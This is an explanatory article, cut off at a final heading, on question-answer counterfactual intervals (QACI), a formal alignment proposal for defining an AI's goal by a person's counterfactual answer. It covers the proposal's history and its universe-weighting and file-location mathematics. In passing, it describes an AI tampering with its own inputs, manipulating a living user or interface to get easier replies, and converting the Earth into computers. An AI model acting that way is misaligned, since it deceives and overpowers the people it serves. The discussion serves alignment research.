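# Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI): defining an AI's goal by what a person would have answered

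## What is QACI, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is a proposal for giving an artificial intelligence a purely mathematical goal that still depends on what a particular person thinks. A computer generates a large random file and shows it to that person, the user, who later replies with another file. The goal refers to the reply the user would have sent if the random file had contained a question instead. The user can use that reply to ask another question in the same way, so a short period of human thought can be extended into a long deliberation. Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the alignment group Orthogonal, devised the scheme and worked out its mathematics with Julia Persson. QACI is pronounced "quashy", according to *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of posts about it.

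### Cindy and the random file

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, recommend that newcomers start with a story about a user called Cindy, though they warn that it is not entirely up to date. Cindy understands the whole scheme, which would fail if she didn't. She starts a first program, which generates one gigabyte of random data from her webcam and perhaps other sources of noise. The program saves the data on her computer and opens it in a text editor, where it appears as pages of gibberish. This file is the question blob. Leake uses "blob" to mean a fixed-length string of bits that is located somewhere in the physical world and serves as a marker.

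Cindy writes a file in reply. The reply matters because it completes the interval, the stretch of time that starts with a file on her screen and ends with a file from her. Its contents matter little, since gibberish contains nothing to answer. The first statement of QACI gave the user a day for this, and a later example allows about a week.

Then she starts a second program, which launches an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. The AI tries to maximise a utility function, a rule for scoring how good an outcome is. Nobody has written this function down. The program specifies it only as whatever function Cindy's reply would have defined if the file had contained "what should the utility function be?" instead of the gibberish. The replacement must be exactly as long as the original, so the question's 36 characters are followed by 999,999,964 spaces.

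The world this specification describes matches ours until the file appears. Cindy opens the editor and finds an English sentence. A random process would practically never produce one, so she can infer that she is in the counterfactual and that her reply will count. A few days are not enough to turn human values into a formula, so she does not try. The rules let her return any mathematical expression that evaluates to a utility function, including one that contains another call to the device. Her first answer is therefore a call with her opening ideas as its question. Another Cindy, at the start of the same interval, finds those notes in the editor and continues from there.

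In the story, Cindy and her colleagues fix the first question in advance, and the counterfactual Cindys write the rest. The AI estimates what the whole process would return and acts on that estimate, without asking anyone a question.

### Why the goal is not simply written down

QACI is a very roundabout way to state a goal, and the argument for it is that stating a goal directly is hard. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a future AI whose goals are a utility function over states of affairs. Such an AI acts on that function even if its designers meant something else. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. If the score counts only the cells, a process that kills the patient can get the highest score. The designer can add terms for survival,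 health and consent, but has no way of telling when the list is complete.

Defining a good outcome by what the AI expects to observe doesn't help either. In Leake's dialogue explaining QACI, one character suggests giving the AI the goal of choosing whatever output will make its predicted inputs look like a nice world. A capable AI would meet that goal by tampering with its inputs.

The alternative is to define the goal through a process that would work out the values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it typically refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more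 the people they wished they were. This is an attractive target, but it leaves open which physical process the AI should consult and how to write "if they knew more" in a formal language. Leake regards QACI as one implementation of extrapolated volition, with the idealised conditions reduced to something fairly concrete: a known person, a known room, and as many repetitions of the same few days as that person wants.

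### Picking out a person without using words

A purely mathematical goal cannot refer to Cindy by name. It has to distinguish her from everything else that could exist by some formal property. The proposals in this tradition all use a formal notion of simplicity to do this.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can be much shorter than one that contains the whole record. The universal prior uses program length to weight hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that could have produced the data, and a program of *l* bits gets a weight of 2^(−*l*), a penalty that *Dreams of AIXI* compares to Occam's razor. If two programs fit the data equally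 well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1024 of the other's weight.

*Hazards for formal specifications*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2011), describes two problems with defining a person in the same way, as the simplest program that reproduces their recorded behaviour. First, if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of the person's behaviour may be essentially that description, which doesn't isolate the person. Second, another agent with far greater resources may be simulating the person. QACI takes the first problem as its starting point. Its formula begins with whole universes and looks for a file inside them, so it never has to separate the person from their surroundings. QACI is still exposed to the second problem, since another agent could control a copy of the scene.

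The scheme also relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. *What is a Counterfactual* places counterfactual questions at the top of a hierarchy of causal questions, above those that an observer could settle by counting. What Cindy would have written is a counterfactual question because she saw gibberish that week, and no experiment can rerun the week with a sentence on the screen instead. The goal still assumes that there is a fact about what she would have written, or at least a well-defined weighting of the possibilities.

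### Christiano's proposal of 2012

Ten years before QACI, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gave what appears to be the first exact goal of this type. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without caveats, but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The discussion under Christiano's short summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, describes the construction in two parts. One is a mathematical description of a particular human brain, found by a brute-force search for a model that explains a set of neuroimaging data. The other is an imaginary computer with unlimited power, which this simulated person can use for as long as necessary. The person eventually causes the computer to output a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number high. Christiano expected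 the person to first build a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, and only then consider what the AI should do. The AI needs well-founded beliefs about the result but doesn't need to run any of this, just as a reader can be fairly sure that the person would not reward torture.

In a later reply on the page *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano separated two ideas in the scheme. The first was to model a person as the simplest program consistent with their observed inputs and outputs. The second was "explicit" extrapolation, which defines a person's considered values by what they would actually do in a favourable environment. Christiano thought the second idea was probably more important, and QACI keeps it but replaces the first.

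Readers of the 2012 summary raised objections that also apply to QACI, some more strongly than others. One was that a person shut in a box for a hundred years to settle a moral question might grow resentful or ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Another was that a person working alone could not build a society of simulated colleagues while also guarding against gradual drift in their own values. QACI partly addresses both objections because no single Cindy lives through more than one interval. Each starts in the state the real Cindy was in that morning, but she can pass on only what fits into a file.

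The essay *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a response to Christiano's post, made a more basic complaint. It argued that handing the problem to simulated humans had "zero practical value", and that researchers should instead study how humans make decisions and how a decision procedure might be idealised by its own standards. This is partly mistaken, because neither Christiano nor Leake asks anyone to emulate a brain before building the AI. The goal has to define the person's output, and the AI has to estimate it. The rest of the complaint is fair, because QACI doesn't explain how to get from Cindy's first notes to a good utility function and relies on her, or some later Cindy, to work it out. Christiano defended the same reliance on grounds of urgency, arguing that people under threat of catastrophe do well to spend their effort on survival and leave the philosophy to someone with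 more time.

### The insulated goal-program and PreDCA

Two further ideas, both from 2022, led directly to QACI. The first was Leake's own "insulated goal-program", which splits the work of building a safe AI into two parts. One team builds a very intelligent AI whose only goal is to run a certain program. Another writes a program that is good to run, for instance one in which simulated researchers study alignment for as long as they need. Because the AI's goal is to run the program as written, the program's author does not have to defend it against a superintelligence looking for loopholes. In its simplest form, the program is deterministic and takes no input, so the AI has nothing to influence.

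An AI with this goal would probably convert the Earth and everything else within reach into computers, and whatever people value would have to survive inside the program. Leake openly accepted this severe drawback. QACI keeps the division of labour and the protection from the AI's influence, but drops the idea that the good future happens inside the computation. It uses the computation only to determine what the AI should do in the outside world.

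The second idea was PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Here the AI looks at a model of the whole universe, itself included, and searches for agents that could have prevented its existence. The person who pressed the start button qualifies, and so does a cat that could have bitten through the power cable. Further criteria, such as closeness in the chain of causes, are supposed to leave only the intended user. The AI then infers a utility function from what this user has done, and maximises it. For the inference Kosoy weighs each candidate utility function *U* as follows:

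weight of *U* ∝ 2^(−K(*U*)) ÷ (share of random policies that do at least as well by *U* as the agent does)

K(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *U*, and a policy is a complete plan of behaviour. The denominator gives more weight to a function that the agent satisfies unusually well, and the numerator gives less weight to a complicated one. In a chess example with invented numbers, "win the game" takes 100 bits to state and one random policy in 2^150 does as well as the player, so its weight is 2^50. "Play exactly these forty moves" fits the player's record even better, since only one random policy in 2^200 matches it, but it takes 250 bits to state, so its weight is 2^(−50). The first reading therefore gets 2^100 times as much weight as the second.

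QACI took two ideas from PreDCA, viewing the universe from outside and, more importantly, serving a fixed user in the past. Leake argues that an AI that asks a living user something and waits for the reply will manipulate the user, or the interface, into giving whichever reply makes its task easiest. It cannot influence an interval that ended before the AI started, though it may misjudge what Cindy would have written.

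A natural worry is that QACI freezes the values of one person on one day. Leake replies that a reasonable user would not ask the AI to enforce their present tastes. They would ask for a world where people can keep reflecting and developing philosophy, and would want only those deeper commitments fixed. That seems right, but it depends entirely on the user being reasonable, because the formula would follow an unreasonable user's answers just as faithfully.

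### What QACI changed

Leake disagreed with Kosoy about what the mathematics should look for. PreDCA searches the universe for something abstract, an agent with goals, and must then check that it has found the human user and not, in Leake's examples, a nearby fly or the process of evolution. Christiano's version searches for a model of a brain. In both cases the formula needs a definition of its target, and a slightly wrong definition may pick out a slightly wrong thing, with no clear sign of the error.

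QACI searches for a one-gigabyte file of random data. Checking whether a string of bits matches the file gives an exact answer and requires no theory of agency, brains or values. The file is also unlikely to turn up elsewhere, because there are 2^8,000,000,000 different files of that size and no short program is likely to print this one. Once the formula has located the file, it replaces it with another, calculates how the universe would then unfold, and looks for the user's reply. Leake describes this as reaching the user "through" physics. The formula contains no description of the user, Cindy, who enters the calculation because she was the one sitting in front of the screen.

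Leake meant the random file and Cindy's answer to work as coordinates that identify which part of the world the AI's goal is about. For this, the file only has to be unmistakable. The AI can learn about Cindy in any way open to it, for example by reading what she has written, talking to her or scanning her brain. Many readers have instead taken the file for training data. One early critic objected that a single question and answer was far too little, since random input could never exercise more than a small part of what a brain can do. The critic is right that a system would learn almost nothing about Cindy's character from her response to a gigabyte of noise, but QACI doesn't require the AI to learn about her that way.

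### Versions of the proposal

Leake first published QACI in late 2022, presenting it as a component with several possible uses. In one, a chain of queries would keep improving a proposed utility function until a user began the reply with a set phrase to show that the work was finished. In another, the AI would consult such a chain at each decision. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, from the same period, described QACI mathematically. In that version, the counterfactual question contained a hypothesis about the world and one action the AI might take, and the user's reply supplied a function for scoring that action.

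The story of Cindy, with its question about a utility function, followed in 2023. The dialogue and the full formalisation by Leake and Persson appeared the same year. The formalisation instead opens with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". The user's reply defines an action-scoring function, which gives each possible output of the AI a number between 0 and 1. The AI runs once, emits a single action and stops. Leake and Persson considered keeping a utility function over worlds but decided against it because it did not seem to help, even by making the user's answer easier for the AI to guess.

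## What picture of the universe does the formula assume?

A mathematical expression cannot point at our universe any more than it can point at Cindy. Leake and Persson therefore describe every universe that a computer could generate, give each a weight, and look for ours among them. Leake calls this modelling the world from the top down, and the dialogue gives the general shape of the calculation:

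score of an action = Σ over hypotheses *h* of prior(*h*) × match(*h*) × value of the action in *h*

A hypothesis consists of a universe and a position in it. Its prior is its weight before any evidence, and its match measures how much it looks like our world. The formula computes the match from the file and the observation blobs, and the value from the user's answer. Most of the assumptions about physics are in the prior.

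### An agent inside its world

Standard models of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent, Alexei, with one inside its world, Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same material, and no controller separates her from it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

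AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is separate from its environment, like Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency". It considers all computable environments, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Its goals concern only what arrives through its input channel.

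In QACI's universes, Cindy, her file and the AI's computer are all patterns in the same world-state, with no separate place for an agent. The goal can therefore refer to a person in the world instead of to the AI's inputs. This solves only part of the problem of embedded agency. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, and it searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it searches for long enough, it finds a valid proof that taking the ten would get it nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and a false premise implies anything. The top-down picture does not explain how an embedded agent should avoid this error. QACI avoids the problem by giving the AI a fixed function from actions to scores, which the AI can maximise much as Alexei would. Leake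 expects the AI to then build a successor that handles embeddedness properly.

Theorists have since studied agents whose hypotheses include themselves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct change to AIXI, letting one universal prior cover both the agent's actions and its observations. They proved that this prior can fail to learn an environment that returns each action as the reward, if an adversary picks the actions. Rescaling the predictions so that they sum to one at each step restores learning in deterministic environments.

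In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) went further and built agents that have a prior over all computable universes and are themselves part of the universe they predict. The agents' predictions converge on the truth if the prior gives the true universe some weight. To guarantee this for agents that predict one another, they used reflective oracles. These are idealised devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device, and they randomise where a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

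This work supports the top-down view by showing that a weighting over universes that contain the reasoner can be consistent, but it doesn't show that QACI's particular weighting is sound. The agents in these proofs have unlimited computing power and learn from a long stream of observations, whereas QACI's formula learns nothing and has to give our universe enough weight from the start.

Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. They doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. QACI assumes equally little about its universes, but the objection is weaker against QACI because the formula is only used to locate a file on the tape.

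### World-states, starting states and futures

The formula builds its universes from three objects. Ω is the set of all world-states. It is countable, meaning that its members can be listed one after another, as all finite strings of bits can. Ωα is a distribution over possible starting states α. Given a world-state, the function Ω→α assigns a mass to each state in its future within the universe that began at α.

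Leake and Persson define the universe of α as Ω→α(α), the masses of all the states that follow from the starting state, which must sum to 1. A universe is therefore a spread of weight over states rather than a single history. The starting state also has to contain the laws of physics, since nothing else in the formula specifies how one state leads to the next.

Leake and Persson sketch an implementation on a universal quantum Turing machine to show that such objects could exist. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. A universal one can run any program written on its tape. A quantum one can be in many configurations at once, each with an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is that configuration's share of the whole. In the sketch, a world-state consists of the tape's contents,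 the machine's internal state and the head's position.

All starting states have the head at cell 0, the same internal state, and no 1s to the left of cell 0. They differ only in the tape, which the formula reads as a binary number *N*:

Ωα(starting state with tape *N*) = (6/π²) · 1/(*N*+1)²

If cells 0 and 2 hold a 1 and the rest hold 0, then *N* = 1 + 4 = 5 and the weight is about 0.61/36, or 0.017. A program that fills *L* cells gives an *N* of roughly 2^*L*, so its weight is roughly 1/4^*L*. Universes with shorter programs therefore get far more weight. Because the machine is universal, it can run any quantum algorithm given the right tape, including our physics if our physics is a quantum algorithm.

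The function for futures is:

Ω→α(ω₁)(ω₂) = *c* · Σ over *n*₁, *n*₂ of *w*(*n*₁) · *w*(*n*₂) · *s*(*n*₁, ω₁) · *s*(*n*₁+*n*₂, ω₂)

Here *s*(*n*, ω) is the share of world-state ω after the machine runs for *n* steps from α. The time weight *w*(*n*) is (6/π²)/(*n*+1)², and *c* is the constant that makes the universe's masses sum to 1. The formula uses the share of ω₁ after *n*₁ steps and the share of ω₂ after *n*₂ more steps, but it doesn't require ω₂ to descend from ω₁.

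Nearer futures have more mass than distant ones, and the search for the user's reply relies on this. For example, suppose that the machine never branches and never repeats a state, so *c* is π²/6. Let ω₁ be its state at step 9. As part of the future of ω₁, the state at step 10 gets a mass of 0.61/(100 × 4), or about 0.0015, and the state at step 19 gets 0.61/(100 × 121), or about 0.00005. The state at step 5 gets no mass, because *n*₂ cannot be negative.

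### Why the weight falls with the square of time

Leake calls the quantity that *w* distributes "realityfluid", a fixed amount of realness shared among everything that exists. For simplicity, the dialogue assumes that all computations exist, so the only open question is where among them we are. It adds that the mathematics is much the same for someone who thinks only some of them are real and is unsure which. A reader can therefore reject the metaphysics and treat the weights as degrees of belief.

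Whatever the weights mean, their sum over an endless run of steps must be finite. Halving the weight at each step would achieve this, but Leake rejects it, drawing on Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In Leake's reading, using a polynomially growing amount of computation is doing something, while using an exponentially growing amount is getting something out of nowhere. Leake concludes that an exponentially small weight should count as not existing, and that a universe should not fade out of existence merely because it has run for a long time.

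A more practical argument leads to the same choice. Our universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if the machine needed only one step per second, which is unrealistically few, halving at every step would multiply the weight of the present by 2^(−4×10^17). A universe that does nothing interesting but has Cindy's gigabyte already written on its starting tape has a weight of about 4^(−8,000,000,000), or 2^(−16,000,000,000), which is tiny but still far larger. The formula would therefore find the file in that universe, where Cindy doesn't exist. With quadratic weights, the age of our universe multiplies the weight by only about 2^(−117), and even a run of 10^120 steps would multiply it by only about 2^(−800).

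Any exponent above 1 gives a finite sum. In the dialogue, Leake admits that 1.01 or 37 would also work, and defends 2 only as a simple number that works. The exact value hardly matters for telling our universe from one with the file on its starting tape, but it could matter when comparing two places that both contain the file and the user and lie at very different times.

The machine has to be quantum for a related reason. Complexity theorists generally expect that ordinary computers need exponentially many steps to simulate some quantum systems. In formal terms, they expect BQP (the problems quantum computers can solve efficiently) to be larger than BPP (the equivalent for ordinary computers with random numbers). Three hundred particles with two states each already have 2^300 amplitudes. An ordinary machine that updates them one by one needs at least 2^300 steps, which the quadratic weights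 turn into a factor of 2^(−600) or less. A whole quantum universe would therefore get almost no weight, whereas a quantum machine can run it without that slowdown.

Leake and Persson want our world-state to have a mass that is "hopefully non-exponentially-small". The sketch achieves this for time but apparently not for branching. They expect individual world-states in a quantum universe to correspond to branches in the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. After a thousand fair quantum coin tosses that leave a record, no single world-state has a share larger than 2^(−1000), and real history contains vastly more such events. Because the search for the file weighs world-states one at a time, a universe that never branches, with the file and the observation blobs on its starting tape, avoids this loss and might outweigh ours. This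 looks like a gap in the sketch. Adding up the shares of all the world-states that contain the file should recover much of the loss, but the published formula doesn't do this.

### The simplicity weighting

The formula also has to weigh things other than universes, such as the programs that read a file out of a world-state. For this Leake and Persson define K⁻, which they call Kolmogorov simplicity. It gives every object in a countable set a positive mass, with more for objects that a short and fast program can produce:

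K⁻(*x*) ∝ Σ 1/(2^|*i*| · (*n*+1))²

The sum covers every program *i* and step count *n* for which the tape of a universal Turing machine holds an encoding of *x* after running *i* for *n* steps. |*i*| is the program's length in bits. Adding one bit to the program or doubling the number of steps cuts the weight to a quarter. A 100-bit program that needs a million steps to print a million zeros contributes about 2^(−240). A program that prints a record of a million coin tosses contributes around 2^(−2,000,000).

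For the masses to sum to 1, the total over all programs and steps must be finite before rescaling. There are 2^*l* programs of length *l*, so the two parts of the sum are:

Σ over *i* of 1/4^|*i*| = Σ over *l* of 2^*l*/4^*l* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2

Σ over *n* of 1/(*n*+1)² = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Each pair of *i* and *n* leaves exactly one tape and so contributes to at most one object. The total is therefore at most 2 × 1.64, or about 3.29. Both sums are finite only because of the square. Without it, the programs of each length would contribute 1 in total, so the sum over lengths would be 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, and the sum over steps would also grow without limit.

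Nobody can compute ordinary Kolmogorov complexity in general, because some programs run forever and no method identifies all of them. K⁻ counts whatever is on the tape at every step, so calculating it doesn't require waiting for a program to stop. For plain strings of bits, a computer with enough time could calculate K⁻ to any accuracy, though this doesn't make QACI computable in practice.

Leake and Persson also expect K⁻ to count repeated information only once, so that a pair of identical files is rated only slightly less simple than a single file. A variant measures the simplicity of an object given some prior information, by measuring the simplicity of the two together and rescaling. The formula uses this variant so that several searches can share one description of, for example, how a laptop stores data.

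### How much depends on the choice of machine?

K⁻ relies on a universal Turing machine and the physics sketch on a universal quantum one, and Leake and Persson specify neither. The standard defence of such a choice is that a universal machine can imitate any other. *Law without law* (2017) states the theorem that for every machine *T* there is a fixed string that, placed before any program, makes the universal machine behave exactly as *T* would. Program lengths on two universal machines therefore differ by no more than a constant.

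If the fixed string has a thousand bits, changing the machine can alter a hypothesis's weight by a factor of roughly 4^1000, apart from differences in speed. That is negligible next to the factor of 4^8,000,000,000 by which writing the file on a starting tape lowers the weight. But two hypotheses that both contain the file and the observation blobs, one with the real Cindy and one with an impostor, might differ by only a few dozen bits. The choice of machine could then determine which of the two gets more weight.

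No one has found a neutral choice of universal machine. Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows that the choice can have a drastic effect on a single string, and proposes averaging over all universal machines, with little weight for those that are hard to imitate on other machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the attempt failed because the required distribution does not exist. According to the same thesis, prediction works with any universal machine, but a bad machine can have drastic consequences when AIXI chooses actions, and no theorem limits the damage. QACI resembles AIXI here because it ranks actions. Its large observation blobs should help by ruling out most wrong universes, but they can't distinguish between universes that contain the same data.

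McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss a theory that deals with the problem by a rule that only statistical claims that hold for every universal machine count as part of the theory. QACI can't simply adopt this rule, because it needs a definite score for each action. A weaker goal would be for the best action to stay the same across a range of reasonable machines, but Leake and Persson give no argument that it would.

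### Is the universe countable and computable?

Physicists usually describe the world with real numbers, of which there are uncountably many, so Leake proposes approximating them. The machine computes one step of the universe with one binary digit of precision, then two steps with two digits, and so on. Every event at a finite distance from the start eventually gets as many digits as it needs. Leake answers the objection that this produces only approximations of us by saying that we might be the approximations and would have no way to tell.

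The dialogue also covers machines with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Such machines could handle real numbers directly. The weighting could be extended to these machines by dividing each oracle call's weight among the infinitely many steps it replaces. Leake leaves them out because ordinary computation seems enough to explain what we observe.

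If our universe is not computable, a familiar defence of AIXI is of limited help to QACI. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI need not assume a computable world, because its prior predicts almost as well as any computable predictor could, whatever the world is like. But QACI needs more than predictions, because it has to change the file in a world-state and work out what the person would do next. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the true world is missing from the hypotheses, estimates of hidden quantities may be bad and the identification of causes may fail. A computable universe could reproduce the file and the observation blobs perfectly and still be wrong about what the person would do if the file were changed.

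Algorithmic idealism, the theory in McQueen and Müller's paper, challenges the picture at a deeper level. Its fundamental elements are a countable set of "self states", which are abstract patterns not located in any world, and a law that gives the chance of passing from one to the next. Müller has developed the view, which the paper contrasts with the realist position that an external physical world exists. If algorithmic idealism is right, there is no fundamental world-state for Cindy's file to be in. But the theory predicts that self states will often behave as if they belonged to a larger computable process, so QACI's universes might still be good approximations, though not the basic reality the formula takes them to be.

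### What would survive a different physics

Leake lists this part of the mathematics among the parts that need more work, and does not express much confidence in how its pieces fit together. The dialogue includes a request for help from someone who understands physics better, particularly on whether many-worlds would let hostile intelligences forge the blobs. One character asks whether the mathematics could be repaired if the whole view proved wrong, and another replies that this would depend on how the view was wrong.

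Much of the formula does not depend on the details of how the universe is modelled. The later steps need a countable set of world-states that programs can read and write, a distribution over starting states, and a function that favours near futures over distant ones. The dialogue first develops the search for a file in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that follow simple rules, where a world-state is the set of live cells. It then moves to general universes without changing the basic idea. A better quantum machine, a different exponent or a new rule for sharing weight among branches could likewise replace the corresponding part of the present sketch. K⁻ would need no change, since it weighs programs and other mathematical objects, whatever machine runs the universe.

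A physics without a clear order of events would be a bigger problem for the formula. The formula has to place the user's reply after the question, so it needs some way to define when one state is in another's future. It also needs world-states that a program can take apart and put back together with a different file inside.

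## How does the formula find a file in that universe and replace it?

The world-state of a universe from the weighted list at one moment is a long string of symbols with no labels. If the universe is ours and the moment is right, the string describes, in an unfamiliar code, the particles of a laptop whose memory chips store Cindy's gigabyte as charge. The formula uses a function called Loc to find this file and to produce versions of the world-state that hold a different file in the same place.

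A comment under *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a post about the strategy of Leake's group, explains why the formula looks for data rather than a physical object. Diamonds and strawberries are very hard to define in a way that would survive a change in our understanding of physics, while pure information seems to depend less on what the world is made of. This is less true of the program that finds the information than of the string of bits itself. To read a laptop's memory out of a description of particles, the program has to contain a good deal of physics, and several parts of Loc exist to limit the complexity this adds.

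### Programs that read the file

In the dialogue, Leake builds Loc in stages, starting in the Game of Life. A program *f* takes a world-state ω, the set of live cells, and outputs a string of *n* bits. For example, it might check *n* cells in a row at a certain place and output 1 for each live cell and 0 for each dead one. The program finds the blob *b* in ω if *f*(ω) = *b*.

Leake allows only deterministic programs that always halt and always give an output. The dialogue's characters first write the definition with functions, until one of them points out that they had been talking about programs and asks whether there is a difference. They differ because a program is a finite text, so all programs can be put on one list and each given a simplicity weight. There are uncountably many functions from an infinite set of world-states to strings, which is too many to list. A drawback of the restriction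 is that even a computer with unlimited time could not produce the exact list of programs that always halt.

The first version of Loc gives each program its simplicity weight K⁻(*f*) if it finds the blob *b* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of these weights measures how easy *b* is to find in ω.

A program can output a gigabyte of noise either by containing the whole file or by containing only instructions for finding it in the world. The first takes eight billion bits, which gives the program a weight of about 4^(−8,000,000,000). If the physics and the address needed for the second took ten million bits (an invented figure), the weight would be about 4^(−10,000,000), which is larger by a factor of 4^7,990,000,000. World-states that contain the file therefore score far higher than those that don't.

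### Taking a world-state apart

QACI has to replace the file with a question as well as read it. Leake therefore has *f* output both the blob and a second string, τ (tau), which can hold everything in the world-state except the blob. A second program, *g*, builds a world-state from a blob and τ.

An early draft in the dialogue requires only that *g*(*b*, τ) = ω, so that putting the original random file back gives the original state. One character objects that *g* has to work for other files too. With this condition alone, *g* could return our world for the original file and an empty universe for every other file.

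But it is hard to write down what *g* should return for another file, because the correct altered world is exactly what the formula is trying to define. Leake's solution is to require that *f* can take apart whatever *g* has put together:

*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ)

*f*(*g*(*b*″, τ)) = (*b*″, τ) for every blob *b*″ of the same length as *b*

The second line is the round-trip condition. Whatever blob *g* inserts, *f* must find it again and recover the same remainder. The blob's length is fixed because, as Leake and Persson remark, replacing bits with a different number of bits makes little sense. Cindy's short question therefore needs almost a billion spaces after it.

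Once a pair of programs has passed, the rest of the formula uses only the function γ (gamma), defined by γ(*b*″) = *g*(*b*″, τ). This function, the blob location, takes any blob and returns the world-state with that blob inserted. If *q* is the random file and *q*′ is a question of the same length, γ(*q*′) is the world in which Cindy is about to open the question.

### A six-bit world

For example, suppose the world-state is the six-bit string ω = 011010 and the blob is *b* = 110. The blob occupies bits 2 to 4.

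The program *f* outputs bits 2, 3 and 4 as the blob and bits 1, 5 and 6 as the remainder. Applied to 011010, it gives the blob 110 and τ = 010. The program *g* reverses this. It writes the first bit of τ, then the blob, then the last two bits of τ. With τ = 010, the eight possible blobs give eight world-states:

| Blob inserted, *b*″ | State built by *g* | Output of *f* on that state |
|---|---|---|
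| 000 | 000010 | (000, 010) |
| 001 | 000110 | (001, 010) |
| 010 | 001010 | (010, 010) |
| 011 | 001110 | (011, 010) |
| 100 | 010010 | (100, 010) |
| 101 | 010110 | (101, 010) |
| 110 | 011010 | (110, 010) |
| 111 | 011110 | (111, 010) |

In every row, *f* recovers the blob that *g* inserted, along with the same τ, so the pair passes. The row for 110 is the original state. If 001 is the code for a question, the replacement γ(001) turns 011010 into 000110, changing only the three bits of the blob.

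Pairs that fail are easy to construct. Suppose *f* still reads bits 2 to 4, but *g* writes the blob into bits 1 to 3 and τ after it. Inserting 110 then gives 110010, where *f* reads 100. A program *f* that always outputs 110 also fails, because it outputs 110 even after *g* has inserted 001.

A slightly cleverer version of that cheat passes. Here *f* reads bits 1 to 3, which are 011, and flips the first and third, giving 110. *g* flips the first and third bits of any blob before writing it to the same place. Inserting 001 then writes 100, which *f* flips back to 001. The round trip works for every other blob too, so the programs count as having found 110 in a place where the world contains 011.

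A pair of programs can find any blob anywhere by using a suitable pattern of flips. The formula penalizes this trick only for its length, since the pattern needs as many bits as the blob. The pattern needs three bits in the toy world, which lowers the weight by a factor of 4³ = 64, and eight billion bits for the gigabyte. The formula therefore relies on the simplicity weighting, rather than the round-trip condition, to favor the file's real location, and this works only because the file is long and random.

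### What the round trip lets through

One of Leake's characters wonders whether the condition is a bit circular, since *f* has to check the work of *g* and the formula picks both. Leake concedes that the condition leaves the two programs a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much", and the six-bit world shows how much they have.

Suppose *f* outputs bits 2 to 4 as the blob and discards the rest, so that τ is empty. Let *g* write its blob into bits 2 to 4 of a state that is otherwise all zeros. Inserting 001 gives 000100, from which *f* reads 001 and again returns an empty τ. The pair passes for all eight blobs. But inserting the original blob gives 011000 instead of the original state, 011010. In a full-sized universe, the corresponding programs would keep the file but erase everything else, including Cindy.

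The early draft required *g*(*b*, τ) = ω, which would have ruled this pair out. The round-trip condition that replaced this requirement doesn't imply it. This looks like an oversight, since Leake and Persson state that giving γ the original blob recovers the original world-state, and they use this in later steps. Requiring both conditions would fix this with no obvious drawback.

Under both conditions, no information about the rest of the world could disappear, because *f* would have to recover τ from every altered state. But the programs could still rearrange that information. Suppose *g* works as in the table, except that it also flips bit 6 whenever the inserted blob is 001, and *f* flips bit 6 back whenever it reads 001. Inserting 001 now gives 000111 instead of 000110. The round trip works for all eight blobs and the original state is intact, but inserting one particular question also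 changes an unrelated part of the world. At full scale, that change could affect Cindy or her desk.

Such a rule makes the programs longer. If it adds 100 bits to them, it divides their weight by 4^100, so the plain version should dominate if there is one. The greater danger is that no version is clearly the plain one. A file on a real laptop may have a copy in working memory, another on the disk and an image on the screen. Replacing only the copy on the disk leaves a machine where that copy doesn't match the others, and replacing all of them takes a longer program.

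Leake's dialogue mentions that the formula could require *f* and *g* to be goal-directed agents trying to locate the blob in the intended way, instead of accepting any programs that work. That would exclude many accidents, but it would need a formal definition of an agent and of what it is trying to do. QACI searches for a string of bits in order to avoid needing such a definition.

### Constrained mass

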